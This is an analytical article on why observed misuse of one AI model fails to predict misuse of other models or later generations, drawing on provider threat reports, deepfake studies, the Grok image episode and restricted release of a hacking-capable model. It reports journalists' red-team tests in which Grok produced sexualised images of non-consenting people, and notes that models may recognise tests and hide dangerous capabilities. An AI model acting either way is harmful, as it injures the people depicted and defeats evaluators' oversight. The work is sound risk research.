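# Generalising observed AI misuse to other models and to the future: the projection problem

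## What it means to project from observed misuse

The most direct evidence of how likely people are to use artificial intelligence (AI) for harm is observed misuse, meaning documented cases of real people doing so, as opposed to tests of what a system could do. Every such case involves particular users, a particular model and a particular period. The people who decide whether to release, restrict or regulate a model usually want to know about some other model, or about next year, so they project from observed misuse of one system at one time to other systems or later times. Goldstein and Sastry (2024) named the difficulty of doing this the projection problem in *The PPOu Framework*, where they listed it among the limits of a kind of evidence they otherwise valued.

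### One provider's finding

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), published in October, describes people the company had caught misusing its models. Its cyber cases involve Russian-speaking, Korean-language and Chinese-language threat actors (people, groups or states that try to cause harm) who used ChatGPT to debug code, draft phishing emails and improve familiar kinds of tools. OpenAI found no evidence that its models had given them "novel offensive capabilities". Announcing the report under the same title, Nimmo, Bumanglag and colleagues (2025) wrote that attackers "bolt AI onto old playbooks to move faster".

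Readers could easily infer from this that AI adds little to cyberattacks. Journalists had made much the same inference earlier that year, when Google reported on the misuse of Gemini, its AI assistant. Computer Weekly quoted the Google team's view that AI was "not yet the game-changer it is sometimes portrayed to be". Analytics India Magazine ran the headline *AI is Not a Game Changer for Threat Actors Yet, Says Google*, which referred to AI in general, though the evidence concerned Gemini. Google's team had worded its own conclusion just as broadly, adding that its industry peers were finding the same.

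The step assumes that other models would have helped these people no more than OpenAI's did. OpenAI's models refused plainly malicious requests. Refusals are one safeguard against misuse, along with classifiers that flag bad requests, account bans and restricted access. Someone who gains little from a model with these safeguards might gain a good deal from an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and run without the developer being able to monitor its use. The Chinese-language group asked ChatGPT how it might automate more of its work with DeepSeek, a rival model, though OpenAI could not confirm whether the group went ahead, or with which model. Four months later, OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) stated that threat actors may use different models at different points in an operation, in which case ChatGPT provides only part of what they gain from AI.

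The belief also rests on a mistaken inference from "nothing new" to "not much". The relevant measure is uplift, which is how much better a threat actor does with an AI system than with the best alternative already available. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) defines a closely related term, *marginal risk*, as the degree to which a given model raises risk beyond what is already within reach. Doing the same thing much faster counts as uplift. Matthews (2026), in *Google issues warning on 'era of autonomous attacks'*, quotes John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google's Threat Intelligence Group, as saying that attackers in November 2026 still mostly went after known, unfixed flaws, "just with much greater speed and scale". OpenAI's finding about novelty could therefore stay true while the number of successful attacks rose.

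A finding about the misuse of one company's models can be correct even if it doesn't hold for other models. Within a month of OpenAI's report, Google Threat Intelligence Group (2025), which tracks attackers across the industry, wrote that attackers had moved past productivity gains and were deploying new AI-enabled malware in live operations. The two reports are consistent because OpenAI's claim covered only its own models.

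### Plausibility, performance and observed use

Goldstein and Sastry wanted a common way to ask whether people are likely to misuse a given system in a given way. They divided the question into three stages, abbreviated as "PPOu" in their title.

*Plausibility* is whether X can do Y even once. Testers usually assess it by red-teaming, which means acting as a hostile user and trying to get the harmful result. The main advantage of red-teaming is that they can do it before release.

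*Performance* is how well X does Y, how reliably and at what cost. Researchers measure it with benchmarks and experiments. In one experiment that Goldstein and Sastry describe, Kreps and Kriner sent letters to 7,132 US state legislators, some written by people and some by a language model. The legislators' offices answered the machine-written letters only a few percent less often. The experiment provides evidence of how well a model could fake public opinion without requiring a propagandist to take part.

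Uplift, meaning how much a model helps beyond what other tools already offer, also needs to be assessed at this stage, and it is easy to overlook. In 2023, Soice and colleagues described an exercise in which MIT students got chatbots to suggest four potential pandemic pathogens. Policymakers and the press picked up the result, but the exercise did not compare chatbots with other tools, such as a search engine. It therefore provided evidence about whether such misuse was plausible, but not about uplift. Goldstein and Sastry note that later studies that tested for uplift "led to a messier picture of the threat".

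At the *observed use* stage, analysts check whether people use X for Y in the real world. This stage is needed even after good work at the earlier ones, because analysts are poor at guessing what a threat actor wants to do and will choose to attempt. Goldstein and Sastry describe a case from the 1980s, when US government analysts feared that if encryption source code became public, the Soviets would use it to break into American networks. The Soviets did not do this, but criminals used encryption to hide from the police. The analysts had predicted the wrong actor and the wrong use, so anyone counting Soviet break-ins would have found none and been wrongly reassured.

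For that reason a useful record of observed use covers three things:

- **Application**: what exactly people do with the system. Testers may worry that terrorists will ask a model for help with a chemical weapon, when in practice terrorists use it to plan the logistics of an ordinary attack.
- **Actor**: who does it. The user might turn out to be a state with little expertise in chemistry and no terrorist group at all.
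- **Frequency**: how often. One person asking once is a very different risk from dozens of groups asking routinely.

Published cases often include some of these and omit the rest. In November 2026 Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described threat actors moving beyond basic prompting to agentic frameworks, software that lets a model use tools and carry out many steps without a person directing each one. Matthews reports that Google's researchers had found one such system on an exposed server, along with data stolen from victims. The application is clear enough, and Google could say of the actor that the operator seemed interested in French media, entertainment and education websites. Google did not disclose how many organisations the system had successfully attacked, so readers have no rate to project to other models or to the future.

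The framework covers only the likelihood of misuse and leaves severity to other research, according to the summary by CSET, the Georgetown research centre where Goldstein worked. Goldstein and Sastry also say they had mainly human users in mind. One person using AI agents can make a great many attempts, so the number of people misusing a model may be a poor guide to the number of attacks.

### Where the record comes from

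Most of what we know about observed use comes from providers monitoring their own systems. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, studied 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It left out banned accounts that lacked enough detail for a thorough assessment.

Nobody has such logs for an open-weight model running on a criminal's own machine. Evidence has to come from outside investigation, through journalists' interviews with the people involved, researchers' work on public traces, leaked chat logs, or unsecured servers. Investigators can see things that a provider cannot, such as how an operation runs day to day, but they often cannot tell which model it uses. *Seeing Is No Longer Believing* (2026), a review of the risks from image generators, warns that public reports of hoaxes rarely confirm which model made the picture. If the model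 is unknown, it is hard to say what one would be projecting from.

Incident databases collect cases from many places so that researchers can compare them. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025) draws lessons from such records and attributes the recent surge in incidents to wider deployment and use of AI. A rising count therefore does not establish that incidents per user have risen. If incidents and users both increase tenfold, people's behaviour may not have changed.

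### The limitation, and two others near it

Goldstein and Sastry write that observed use of a system today "may not generalize to other systems or to the future", because intentions or capabilities may change. They mention that threat actors who ignored earlier generations of a tool could start adopting it, and that newer systems could be useful for a particular misuse where older ones were not. There is often an adoption lag, a delay between a capability becoming available to threat actors and their using it, so an absence of misuse in the first months after a release is weak evidence about the years that follow.

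People often confuse this limitation with incomplete data, which Goldstein and Sastry list separately. Threat actors hide, and the detection rate (the share of real misuse that someone notices and records) may be low or vary between groups. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that the occurrence of AI-enabled scams, fraud and blackmail is well documented, but systematic data on their prevalence remain limited. These gaps concern present misuse, and someone could have a perfect record of every misuse of ChatGPT in 2025 and still not know the rate of misuse on a different model in 2027. *Seeing Is No Longer Believing* also lists the two limitations separately, noting that the review cannot estimate undetected private abuse and that later model releases may change what it says about capabilities.

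The other neighbouring problem is what Goldstein and Sastry call the capability elicitation problem. A tester who fails to get a model to do something cannot be sure that a better prompt, an added tool or a second try would also have failed. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, makes the related point that measured performance varies substantially with prompts, tools, time and the user's expertise. Bengio and colleagues add that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release. Elicitation concerns what a model can do, whereas projection starts from what people have done with one. The two problems overlap when users discover, say, a year after release, how to get much more out of a model, because its misuse rate can then change even though the model has not.

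### The inference in premises

Written out, a projection from observed misuse looks like this:

1. Over a certain period, threat actors used system X for misuse Y at a certain rate.
2. The record of that rate is accurate.
3. The new system, the threat actors and their surroundings are alike in the relevant respects to those behind the record.
4. So the rate of Y on the new system, or in the later period, will be similar.

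The projection problem concerns premise 3, whereas incomplete data is a fault in premise 2. Almost nobody states premise 3, and it assumes a lot. The new system has to resemble the old one in price and safeguards as well as abilities. The threat actors must have roughly the same goals and skill as before, face similar defences, and have similar alternative tools available. The resemblance only has to hold for whatever drives Y, but identifying those factors requires an explanation of why people misused the old system at the rate they did, which a count of misuse cases does not provide.

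A made-up example shows how far apart the premises are. Suppose a provider finds phishing on 30 of every million accounts, and an audit puts its detection rate at one half. The true rate is then 60 per million. Now suppose the provider's next model is so much better at phishing that twice as many criminals use it. The rate there will be 120, and the carefully corrected figure of 60 is too low by the same factor as the raw count was. In symbols, if *m* is the measured rate, *d* the detection rate and *k* the ratio of the new true rate to the old one, then the new rate is (*m*/*d*) × *k*. Better monitoring helps with *d*. To project is to assume that *k* is close to 1, and data on the old system alone cannot establish that. (Goldstein and Sastry suggest expert forecasting as one way to get at it.)

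### Too low and too high

In both of Goldstein and Sastry's illustrations, misuse rises above what the record would suggest, and the projection in the opening case here would also underestimate misuse. Another figure in OpenAI's 2025 report could lead readers to the same mistake. The company estimated that people use ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times more often than they use it for scams. That ratio depends on ChatGPT's vast number of public users, who paste in suspicious messages and ask about them. A model that a criminal group runs for itself has no such users, so applying the ratio to it would make it seem far more benign than it is.

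There is no logical reason to assume that direction, though. In the made-up example, *k* could equally be one half, because the next model came with stricter safeguards or because defenders had closed off the easy targets. A high rate may also partly reflect displacement, the movement of threat actors to another system when one becomes harder to use. A lightly guarded model that collects everyone banned elsewhere will show a lot of misuse, but that doesn't mean every model of similar ability will show as much. Adding up tallies across providers can also count the same actor more than once. OpenAI found that an influence operation Anthropic had exposed in 2025 was linked to an actor that OpenAI had disrupted the year before. Treating each company's tally as a sample of separate groups, and scaling it up to the whole industry, would count that actor at least twice.

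Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" for policymakers, who may entrench ineffective measures if they act too early and leave society exposed if they wait for conclusive data. Policymakers can't avoid this dilemma by refusing to project from observed misuse, because a decision to wait also depends on a view about what is coming.

Some providers therefore project openly. Anthropic drew 13,873 observations of malicious activity from its banned accounts, and offers the resulting report as a guide to how threat actors will probably misuse more capable models in the near future. The report projects how models will be misused more than how often. That may be the safer kind of projection, because OpenAI also repeatedly saw threat actors fitting AI into workflows they already had. But Anthropic also found that the behaviours that distinguished its highest-risk users, such as letting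 the model run an attack with no human intervention, were not yet in the standard catalogue of attackers' techniques.

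## From one model to another

A projection from one model to another can fail even when both are available in the same month and score the same on every benchmark. The models may still differ in their safeguards, their price, the app or website through which people use them, and the kind of people they attract.

### The misuse rate as a product

One way to keep track of these differences is to write the number of successful cases of a given misuse, on a given system over a given period, as a product of four factors:

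cases = *N* × *c* × *p* × *h*

Here *N* is the number of would-be misusers, *c* is the share of them who choose this system, *p* is the share of those users whom the safeguards don't stop, and *h* is the share of the users they don't stop for whom the system's help is enough.

In an invented example, 1,000 people want to misuse AI. A fifth of them choose system A, a hosted model, which people can reach only through its developer's servers. Its safeguards stop 90% of those who choose it, and its help is enough for half of the rest, so there are 1,000 × 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 10 cases. System B is an open-weight model of the same ability. Only 5% choose it because it is awkward to install, but nothing stops them once they have it, so there are 1,000 × 0.05 × 1 × 0.5 = 25 cases.

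An analyst with only A's record would see 10 cases among 200 users, a rate of 5%. That rate predicts two or three cases among B's 50 users, but the true number is 25. The two models are equally capable in this example, so the tenfold error comes entirely from *p*.

The same total can also arise in different ways. A system with no safeguards would have 10 cases if its help were enough for only one user in twenty (1,000 × 0.2 × 1 × 0.05). Its total could rise tenfold if its developer made the model more capable, while A's could rise that much if its developer removed the safeguards.

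### What can differ between two systems

**Capability** mainly affects *h*, and once the help is good enough, a better model makes little difference to whether a given attack works. Attackers may also be able to make up for a weaker model by running it for longer or building specialised software around it, as *How Durable is Our Visibility into AI Cyberattacks?* points out.

**Safeguards** act on *p*. Goldstein and Sastry warn that even the results of red-teaming may not carry over to another model, because its training or guardrails differ. They add that threat actors may have a variant of a model without guardrails, so researchers should probably test several variants. For an open-weight model such variants are easy to make. The developers of Wan, an open-weight video generator, reported filtering inappropriate material out of its training data, and other people then trained it further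 to produce such material anyway. Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026), in *From Celebrities to Anyone*, collected sexual deepfakes from the Adult Requests board of 4chan, an anonymous forum, over 41 days early in 2026. They attributed 66.5% of the videos to Wan. The Stable Diffusion family, which is also open-weight, accounted for 42.4% of the fully synthetic images. (These shares rest on a commercial detector's best guess at the source model, so they are approximate.)

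A provider that hosts a model can quickly tighten its safeguards or withdraw it. Once the weights are public, it is usually too late to do either. Users of the board shared explicit fine-tuned models mostly through one archive site, and 63% of the models there had disappeared from their original host at least once but could still be downloaded.

**Price and access** affect how many people choose a system. Cui and colleagues report that generating images with one popular open-weight model takes a graphics card with 8 GB of memory, while generating video with Wan takes 24 GB, which they say many users can't afford. But people don't need the hardware themselves. Some commercial sites charge as little as $0.06 to digitally undress the person in a photograph, and 4chan users without the skill or equipment post photographs for others to alter. One person who fulfilled such requests produced 780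 items. An open-weight model can therefore be used to harm more people than its technically able users would target on their own.

Monitoring affects both how often a model is misused and how much of that misuse is recorded. A provider that reads its logs can ban repeat offenders, which lowers *p*, and can also count them. Neither is possible when someone runs an open-weight model on their own machine. Even with hosted models, attackers who split a job between providers leave each one with a fragment that may look harmless. A provider may also find the results of AI misuse without finding the misuse in its own logs. Google, for example, found an AI-developed exploit for a previously unknown software flaw and did not attribute it to Gemini. If misuse reports mention hosted models far more often than open-weight ones, some of the gap will be due to hosted models being monitored more closely.

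Who uses a system, and what its owners allow, can change the nature of the misuse as well as the amount. In earlier studies of sexual deepfakes, only 4.7% of the targets were not celebrities, whereas Cui and colleagues found 55.8% on 4chan. This is partly because a single photograph is now enough, where older methods needed many. But MrDeepfakes, the site that supplied much of the earlier evidence, also allowed only celebrities as targets, and 4chan had no such rule. Anyone who projected from MrDeepfakes to deepfakes in general would have mistaken the effect of that rule for evidence that private individuals had little to fear.

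**Product features** remain, and the case of Grok below shows how large their effect can be.

### When users move

So far the example has treated the users of A and B as separate groups. Now suppose A's provider starts asking for proof of identity, and half of A's 200 would-be misusers move to B.

| | Users | Not stopped | Successful cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| A before | 200 | 20 | 10 |
| B before | 50 | 50 | 25 |
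| A after | 100 | 10 | 5 |
| B after | 150 | 150 | 75 |

The total rises from 35 to 80, while A's record improves. The provider could truthfully announce that misuse of its model had halved.

Safeguards are still useful here. Without them, A would have had 100 cases and the total would have been 125 instead of 80. The effect of people leaving A depends on how many of them go on to B. The 100 leavers take 5 cases away from A, and each one who moves to B adds half a case, so the total falls only if fewer than 10 of them move there. The rest would have to give up or go somewhere that serves them worse.

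The table also assumes that the leavers are a random half of A's users, but people blocked by A's safeguards have the most reason to leave. If all 100 leavers had been blocked, A would keep its 10 cases and the total would be 85.

*How Durable is Our Visibility into AI Cyberattacks?* lists three conditions, any one of which would probably be enough for attackers to abandon hosted models: open-weight models become about as cost-effective, safeguards become too restrictive for attacks, or most attacks turn out not to need the best models. These predictions are plausible, but nobody has tracked large numbers of banned users from one model to the next.

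The closest measurement concerns websites. In April 2025 the US House of Representatives passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which makes it a federal crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones. Within a week the website MrDeepfakes shut down after a service provider cut it off. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, examined what happened next on three other sites. They used synthetic control to estimate what would have happened on each site without these events. The estimate was a weighted average of the site's sections for other kinds of pornography, which had tracked the deepfake section beforehand.

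Activity rose above the estimate on all three sites. The Adult Requests board on 4chan had about 3,294 more posts a week than expected. A second site, which the researchers do not name, had 737 more posts and 111 more newly active contributors a week. The section for AI-generated material on a third site had 103 more posts, while other sections the researchers examined on that site showed no significant change.

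It is less clear how much of this was displacement. On the second site the rise began in mid-March, before the House vote and around a British enforcement deadline. 4chan was offline for much of late April, and the researchers had only nine comparison boards there, too few for the result to reach the usual threshold for statistical significance. They also counted posts and contributors on the receiving sites but did not track individual users moving from MrDeepfakes. The excess on 4chan comes to roughly 76,000 posts in 23 weeks, whereas earlier researchers had counted 48,734 posts on MrDeepfakes altogether. The two counts are not equivalent, since many 4chan posts are requests or replies, but newcomers probably account for some of the increase. The study provides fairly good evidence that the closure of the best-known site, even with a new law on the way, did not bring a general decline,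 although tracking only MrDeepfakes would have shown a fall to zero.

### Carrying a result over by reweighting

Sometimes one can correct for a difference between two groups of users. Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, set out when this works. They call a result *transportable* if one can calculate it for a new population from an experiment on the old one and observational data on the new one. They also complain that researchers tend to "declare threats in public and make assumptions in private". Goldstein and Sastry's projection problem is a threat in this sense, a statement of what might go wrong. Pearl and Bareinboim wanted a list of the assumptions that, if true, would justify applying the result to the new population.

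Their simplest example is a medical trial in Los Angeles whose results someone wants to apply to New York, where people are older on average. If the treatment works equally well in both cities for people of the same age, the effect in New York is the effect for each age group in Los Angeles, weighted by how common that group is in New York:

*P*\*(*y* | do(*x*)) = Σ<sub>*z*</sub> *P*(*y* | do(*x*), *z*) *P*\*(*z*)

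Here *x* is the treatment, *y* is the outcome and *z* is the age group. The term do(*x*) means that the experimenter assigns the treatment instead of people choosing it themselves. The star marks the new population.

Now let the treatment be access to a model, the outcome be success at some harmful task, and *z* be skill. Suppose 2% of novices and 40% of experts succeed in an experiment. In a population of 90% novices and 10% experts, the overall success rate is 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 40% = 5.8%. In a population that is half novices and half experts, it is 0.5 × 2% + 0.5 × 40% = 21%. Applying the 5.8% rate to the second population would give an estimate that is too low by a factor of almost four. Reweighting by skill fixes this completely if the mix of skills in the new population is known, but for users of an open-weight model it usually isn't.

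There are also cases in which the mix is known and reweighting still gives the wrong answer.

Reweighting can go wrong when the analyst has only a proxy for the thing that matters. Pearl and Bareinboim imagine that the Los Angeles researchers recorded language proficiency instead of age. Whether to reweight then depends on why proficiency differs between the two cities, which the analyst can't learn from the data alone. Similarly, an AI provider might judge users' skill by how technical their prompts sound. Suppose 80% of one model's technical-sounding users are experts, giving the group a success rate of 32.4%. On another model, novices paste in expert-written prompts, so only 20% of the technical-sounding users are experts and the group's true success rate is 9.6%. An analyst who reweighted by prompt style would estimate a rate more than three times too high.

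Another problem arises when the treatment changes the variable used for weighting. If a model teaches its users, their skill after a month of using it is partly a result of the model. The weights should then reflect the skill levels the new population would have once it had the model too, so a survey taken beforehand would give the wrong weights.

Reweighting also assumes that the two populations share some mechanism. Pearl and Bareinboim draw causal diagrams and mark every point at which the populations might differ. If they might differ everywhere in the diagram, nothing carries over from the old population, and the analyst has to study the new one from scratch. *A General Algorithm for Deciding Transportability of Experimental Results* (Bareinboim and Pearl, 2013) gives a complete procedure for working out what can be carried over, but the analyst has to supply the assumptions about what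 the two populations have in common.

That last requirement is the hard one for AI models. In the trial, people in New York would take the same drug as people in Los Angeles, but moving from one model to another is like changing the drug. The rates of 2% and 40% apply to the model in the experiment. If a different model helped novices with a step they had been unable to complete, 10% of them might succeed. The overall rate in the population with few experts would then be 13%, which nobody could have predicted from information about users alone. Pearl and Bareinboim mention work by Hernán and VanderWeele on this kind of question, predicting the effect of one version of a treatment from experiments with another, and regard it as a special case of their theory. The theory allows such a prediction if there is a good account of how the versions differ.

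Observed misuse is also hard to generalise to another model because people chose the model they used, rather than being assigned one as in an experiment. An expert who picks a heavily monitored chatbot for a crime may not be much like other experts. Controlled studies of uplift are a better starting point for reweighting, though they don't measure who would attempt misuse.

### Grok in January 2026

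In December 2025 xAI gave its chatbot Grok the ability to edit images. Anyone on the social network X could reply to a photograph and ask Grok's public account to change it, and the result appeared in the same thread. On 31 December Elon Musk, who controls both companies, shared a picture that Grok had made of him in a bikini.

Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, found that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in the nine days from 31 December, compared with 311,762 in the nine days before. They conservatively estimated that 41% of the 4.4 million, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated about three million sexualised images, including about 23,000 of children, over a period that began two days earlier. According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's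 AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*, the group classified 12,995 of 20,000 randomly sampled images as sexualised and applied that proportion to a total of 4.6 million images.

The estimates differ mostly because they count different things. The Center included men and children, and classed a person in swimwear as sexualised. AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) instead counted images of people in minimal attire, which made up 53% of those it examined. The scale is not in doubt, but none of these counts shows how many of the people had consented, so three million is better understood as the number of sexualised images than as the number of victims.

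Would anyone have predicted this from the record of other image models? Probably not, and the reason has little to do with how good Grok was at editing pictures. People had been able to make far more explicit images for years with open-weight models and dedicated "nudifier" sites. Conger and colleagues note that MrDeepfakes hosted 43,000 videos at its peak in 2023. (A video takes much more work than a still of someone in a bikini, so the comparison exaggerates the difference.)

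Grok stood apart partly because of its product design. Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026), in *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, describe the older process as four steps: find a tool, obtain a photograph of the target, generate the image in private, and post it. On X the photograph was often there already, and a single public reply was enough to have the image generated and posted. This raised *c*, the share of would-be misusers who chose Grok. It very likely raised *N* as well, because many of the people who joined in would never have looked for a nudifier. The formula is easiest to use when the pool of would-be misusers is fixed, but a feature that turns misuse into a public joke can enlarge it.

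Safeguards were the other difference. Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk's Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026) describes how nine journalists tested Grok after X announced restrictions. They gave it photographs and told it that the people in them had not consented. Grok produced sexualised images for 45 of 55 prompts in the first round, according to Malwarebytes, and for 29 of 43 in the second, according to the Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images*. The journalists put identical or nearly identical requests to ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta's Llama, and got no images. Journalists writing test prompts are not real misusers, so these figures can't be used as *p* in the formula, but such a wide gap between systems tested in the same way is hard to explain except by safeguards.

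The volume also followed decisions about the product. It rose fourteenfold in nine days and fell significantly after X restricted image generation by Grok's account to paying users on 8 January. Capability still mattered, since none of this could have happened before Grok could edit photographs. But misuse on this scale was unusual, even though that ability was common by then.

A week later X barred requests for real people in revealing clothing. Fontana and colleagues collected public conversations with Grok from 19 February to 27 March 2026. In 3.05% of the 50,041 conversations in which Grok generated an image, they confirmed that users had explicitly asked for a sexualised image of a real person and received one. The figure is 2.94% without the cases in which users presented themselves as the person in the picture. These figures can't be compared with the 41% or 65% from January to judge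 whether the restrictions worked, because the January figures are shares of images judged by how they look, while the later ones are shares of conversations and require an explicit request. Fontana and colleagues have no comparable data from before the restrictions, and say that they can't tell whether the rate rose, fell or stayed the same. The restrictions also didn't originally cover Grok's own app and website, where people could continue in private and studies of public posts couldn't observe them.

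The four factors leave out how often each person misuses the model. In their study, the confirmed cases came from 839 users, about 4% of those who asked for images, and nine of those users were responsible for a fifth of the total. When so few people account for so many cases, the rate can change a good deal because a few of them leave or arrive from somewhere else.

### Claude Mythos Preview and restricted release

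Grok was open to nearly everyone, but in April 2026 Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview, which it described as "strikingly capable" at finding and exploiting flaws in software. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* explains that, instead of releasing the model generally, Anthropic assembled a consortium, Project Glasswing, whose members would use it to strengthen existing code.

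Almost no would-be misuser can choose Mythos Preview, so *c* is close to zero, and the product is close to zero for any value of *h*. A lack of reported attacks with the model would be good news, but we would expect it however much the model could help an attacker.

Restricted release also confounds comparisons of misuse across models. Developers restrict a model because they think it is dangerous, and the restriction then keeps its misuse low. Recorded misuse could therefore easily fall as capability rises, making the most dangerous models appear the least misused. Medicine has the same problem in reverse. If doctors give a drug only to their sickest patients, those who take it will die more often than those who don't, even if it helps them.

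Despite the restriction, a handful of people in a private online forum got access on the day of the announcement, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026). One of them worked for an Anthropic contractor, and the group guessed where to find the model from leaked knowledge of the company's past practices. Fortune (2026) relayed Bloomberg's report that the group had used the model regularly since then, though not for cyberattacks.

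The people who got hold of a powerful hacking model without permission reportedly did no harm, but this is weak evidence of what others would do with one. Suppose there were five of them. Even if 45% of such people would attack someone, there would be a 5% chance of finding no attackers among five (0.55<sup>5</sup> ≈ 0.05), so the data can't rule out a rate that high. Members of a forum who enjoy getting into unreleased models are also a poor sample of criminals or intelligence services. And the claim that they did nothing harmful came from press reports while Anthropic was still investigating the access.

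One also could not project from Mythos Preview to a public model of similar ability. Anthropic later released such a model, Claude Fable 5, with guardrails that *How Durable is Our Visibility into AI Cyberattacks?* calls extremely restrictive. Wider access to Fable 5 pushes misuse up, while its stronger safeguards push it down, and we cannot estimate the size of either effect from the record of Mythos Preview.

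### When evidence does transfer

Evidence of misuse can carry over from one model to another, so not every model has to be studied from scratch. For it to carry over, the two models should be about equally good at the task in question, the same people should be using them, and those people should be able to swap one for the other without changing much else.

Software in which the model is a replaceable part comes closest to meeting the last condition. Criminals have used open-source tools for AI-assisted penetration testing, such as PentestGPT and HexStrike-AI, in real attacks, and anyone can download and study them. If such a tool runs with several models, much of what investigators learn from an attack that used one of them, such as the order of the steps, will apply to the others. The success rate may carry over less well, since a model may refuse or get stuck halfway. The sharing of tools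 may not last, because developers may withhold them for fear of misuse, as the maker of HexStrike-AI did with parts of its toolset, and more capable models may write their own.

Evidence about actors also tends to remain relevant when they switch models. A group that used one chatbot to write phishing emails will probably want phishing emails from the next one. The group's goals did not come from the chatbot, so they are a better basis for projection than its success rate with that chatbot.

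Research on public repositories of image models was a good guide to the models used to make deepfakes on 4chan, but a bad guide to the victims. Before anyone had looked closely at 4chan, Hawkins and colleagues studied these repositories and found that people who built deepfake models mostly started from the Stable Diffusion family and Flux, another open-weight model. Cui and colleagues later found the same models behind the images posted on 4chan, because its users were drawing on the same supply of fine-tuned models. Of the explicit models of particular people that users shared on the board, 98.6% depicted female celebrities, yet most of the deepfakes there were of people who weren't famous. Making those required one photograph and no special model, so a study of repositories could not detect them.

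Even when a rate measured on one model doesn't apply to another, it can sometimes serve as a lower limit. If B is at least as capable as A, has no stronger safeguards and is no harder to use, then similar people should succeed with B at least as often as they did with A. In the invented example, A's 5% was a valid minimum for B, although it was far below B's actual rate of 50%.

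## From one generation of models to the next

Evidence about one model applies most safely to another that is about equally good at the task, but developers build each new generation to be better than the last. Misuse also need not grow in proportion to ability. Models can improve steadily while hardly anyone manages to misuse them, until another improvement of the same size lets many people do so.

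### Ten steps in a row

If a task has ten steps that must all succeed, and each succeeds independently with probability *r*, the whole task succeeds with probability *r*<sup>10</sup>.

| Reliability of each step | Success on the whole task |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 65% | 1.3% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

The first four rows are equally spaced, as if each generation of models made every step 15 percentage points more reliable. Going from 50% to 65% adds about one percentage point to the chance of finishing the task, while going from 80% to 95% adds 49. Someone with records of only the first two generations would reasonably call the tool useless. In the four-factor formula, a steady rise in *r* produces a jump in *h*, the share of users for whom the help is enough. Once people learn that the tool works, more of them will probably choose it, so *c* rises too.

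Models are rarely equally good at every step of a task. Bengio and colleagues describe leading systems as "jagged" because they can answer expert-level science questions but tend to struggle with physical space and with recovering from basic errors in longer workflows. If a task has ten steps, and a model manages nine of them 99% of the time but the tenth only 5% of the time, it will finish the task 4.6% of the time. Perfecting the nine good steps would raise that to just 5%, whereas bringing the weak step up to 95% would raise it to 87%. A developer could therefore release a model that scores better on most tests but is hardly more capable of misuse, and then release another whose one modest-looking improvement makes misuse much more likely to succeed.

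Testing each step of a task separately gives earlier warning than testing the whole task, but the warning may still come too late. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, point out that developers count on seeing "precursor" abilities before dangerous ones. The gap between the two may be shorter than the interval between tests, or the same advance may produce both at once.

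### Shared causes, retries and human help

Assuming that steps succeed independently usually makes the curve too steep. Suppose a model's success rate per step is 99% in half of its ten-step jobs and 61% in the other half. The average is still 80%, but the model finishes 46% of jobs instead of 11%, because its successes are concentrated in the jobs it is good at. If the next generation manages 99% and 91%, an average of 95%, it finishes 65%. The same improvement in the average adds 19 percentage points, compared with 49 if the steps were independent.

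The jump comes earlier when users can retry failed steps. If a user can tell that a step has failed and try it once more, a reliability of 80% per step becomes 96%, and the chance of finishing all ten steps rises from 11% to 66%. A user who can't tell which step failed has to repeat the whole task, and needs about ten complete runs to do as well. Fast feedback therefore helps a lot. A hacker often learns within seconds whether a command has worked, while a novice in a laboratory may wait days for cells to grow. Retrying doesn't help if the model makes the same mistake every time.

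Better software around a model can have as large an effect as a new model. Barnett and Thiergart cite a test in which GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of a set of software flaws. When other researchers gave the same model better tools and a better procedure, it exploited 71% on the first try and all of them when allowed several attempts.

People can also do the steps that a model does badly. If the model succeeds at each step 80% of the time, an expert who can do five of the ten steps without fail will finish 33% of the time, three times as often as a novice who needs the model for every step. At 95% per step, the expert finishes 77% of the time and the novice 60%. Experts reach a useful success rate earlier, while novices see a sharper jump later. A record of misuse from a period when only experts benefited would therefore be a poor guide to misuse in the following period.

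### Better, new or merely cheaper

A newer model may do an old task better, do a task that earlier models couldn't, or do an old task so cheaply that more people attempt it. The old model's record of misuse is more useful in some of these cases than in others.

A model that does a task better increases misuse only if that task was holding attackers back. Because language models write fluent emails, Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025), in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, looked for a surge in phishing after the release of ChatGPT. The FBI recorded no notable increase in reports in 2023. An industry group saw a sudden drop that year, which it attributed to the closure of a service that gave away internet domain names. Lukošiūtė and Swanda infer that writing emails was probably not what limited phishing, though they allow that attackers may have been slow to adopt the tools. If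 they are right about what limited phishing, even a model that wrote perfect emails would have added little.

When a new model can do a task that older models could not, the record of how people misused the older models contains no cases of that task. *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, notes that GPT-4 could explain step by step how to use protein-design software, but newer agents can increasingly carry out some design work themselves. A lack of cases in which people misused GPT-4 as an automated designer would therefore not show that they chose to hold back.

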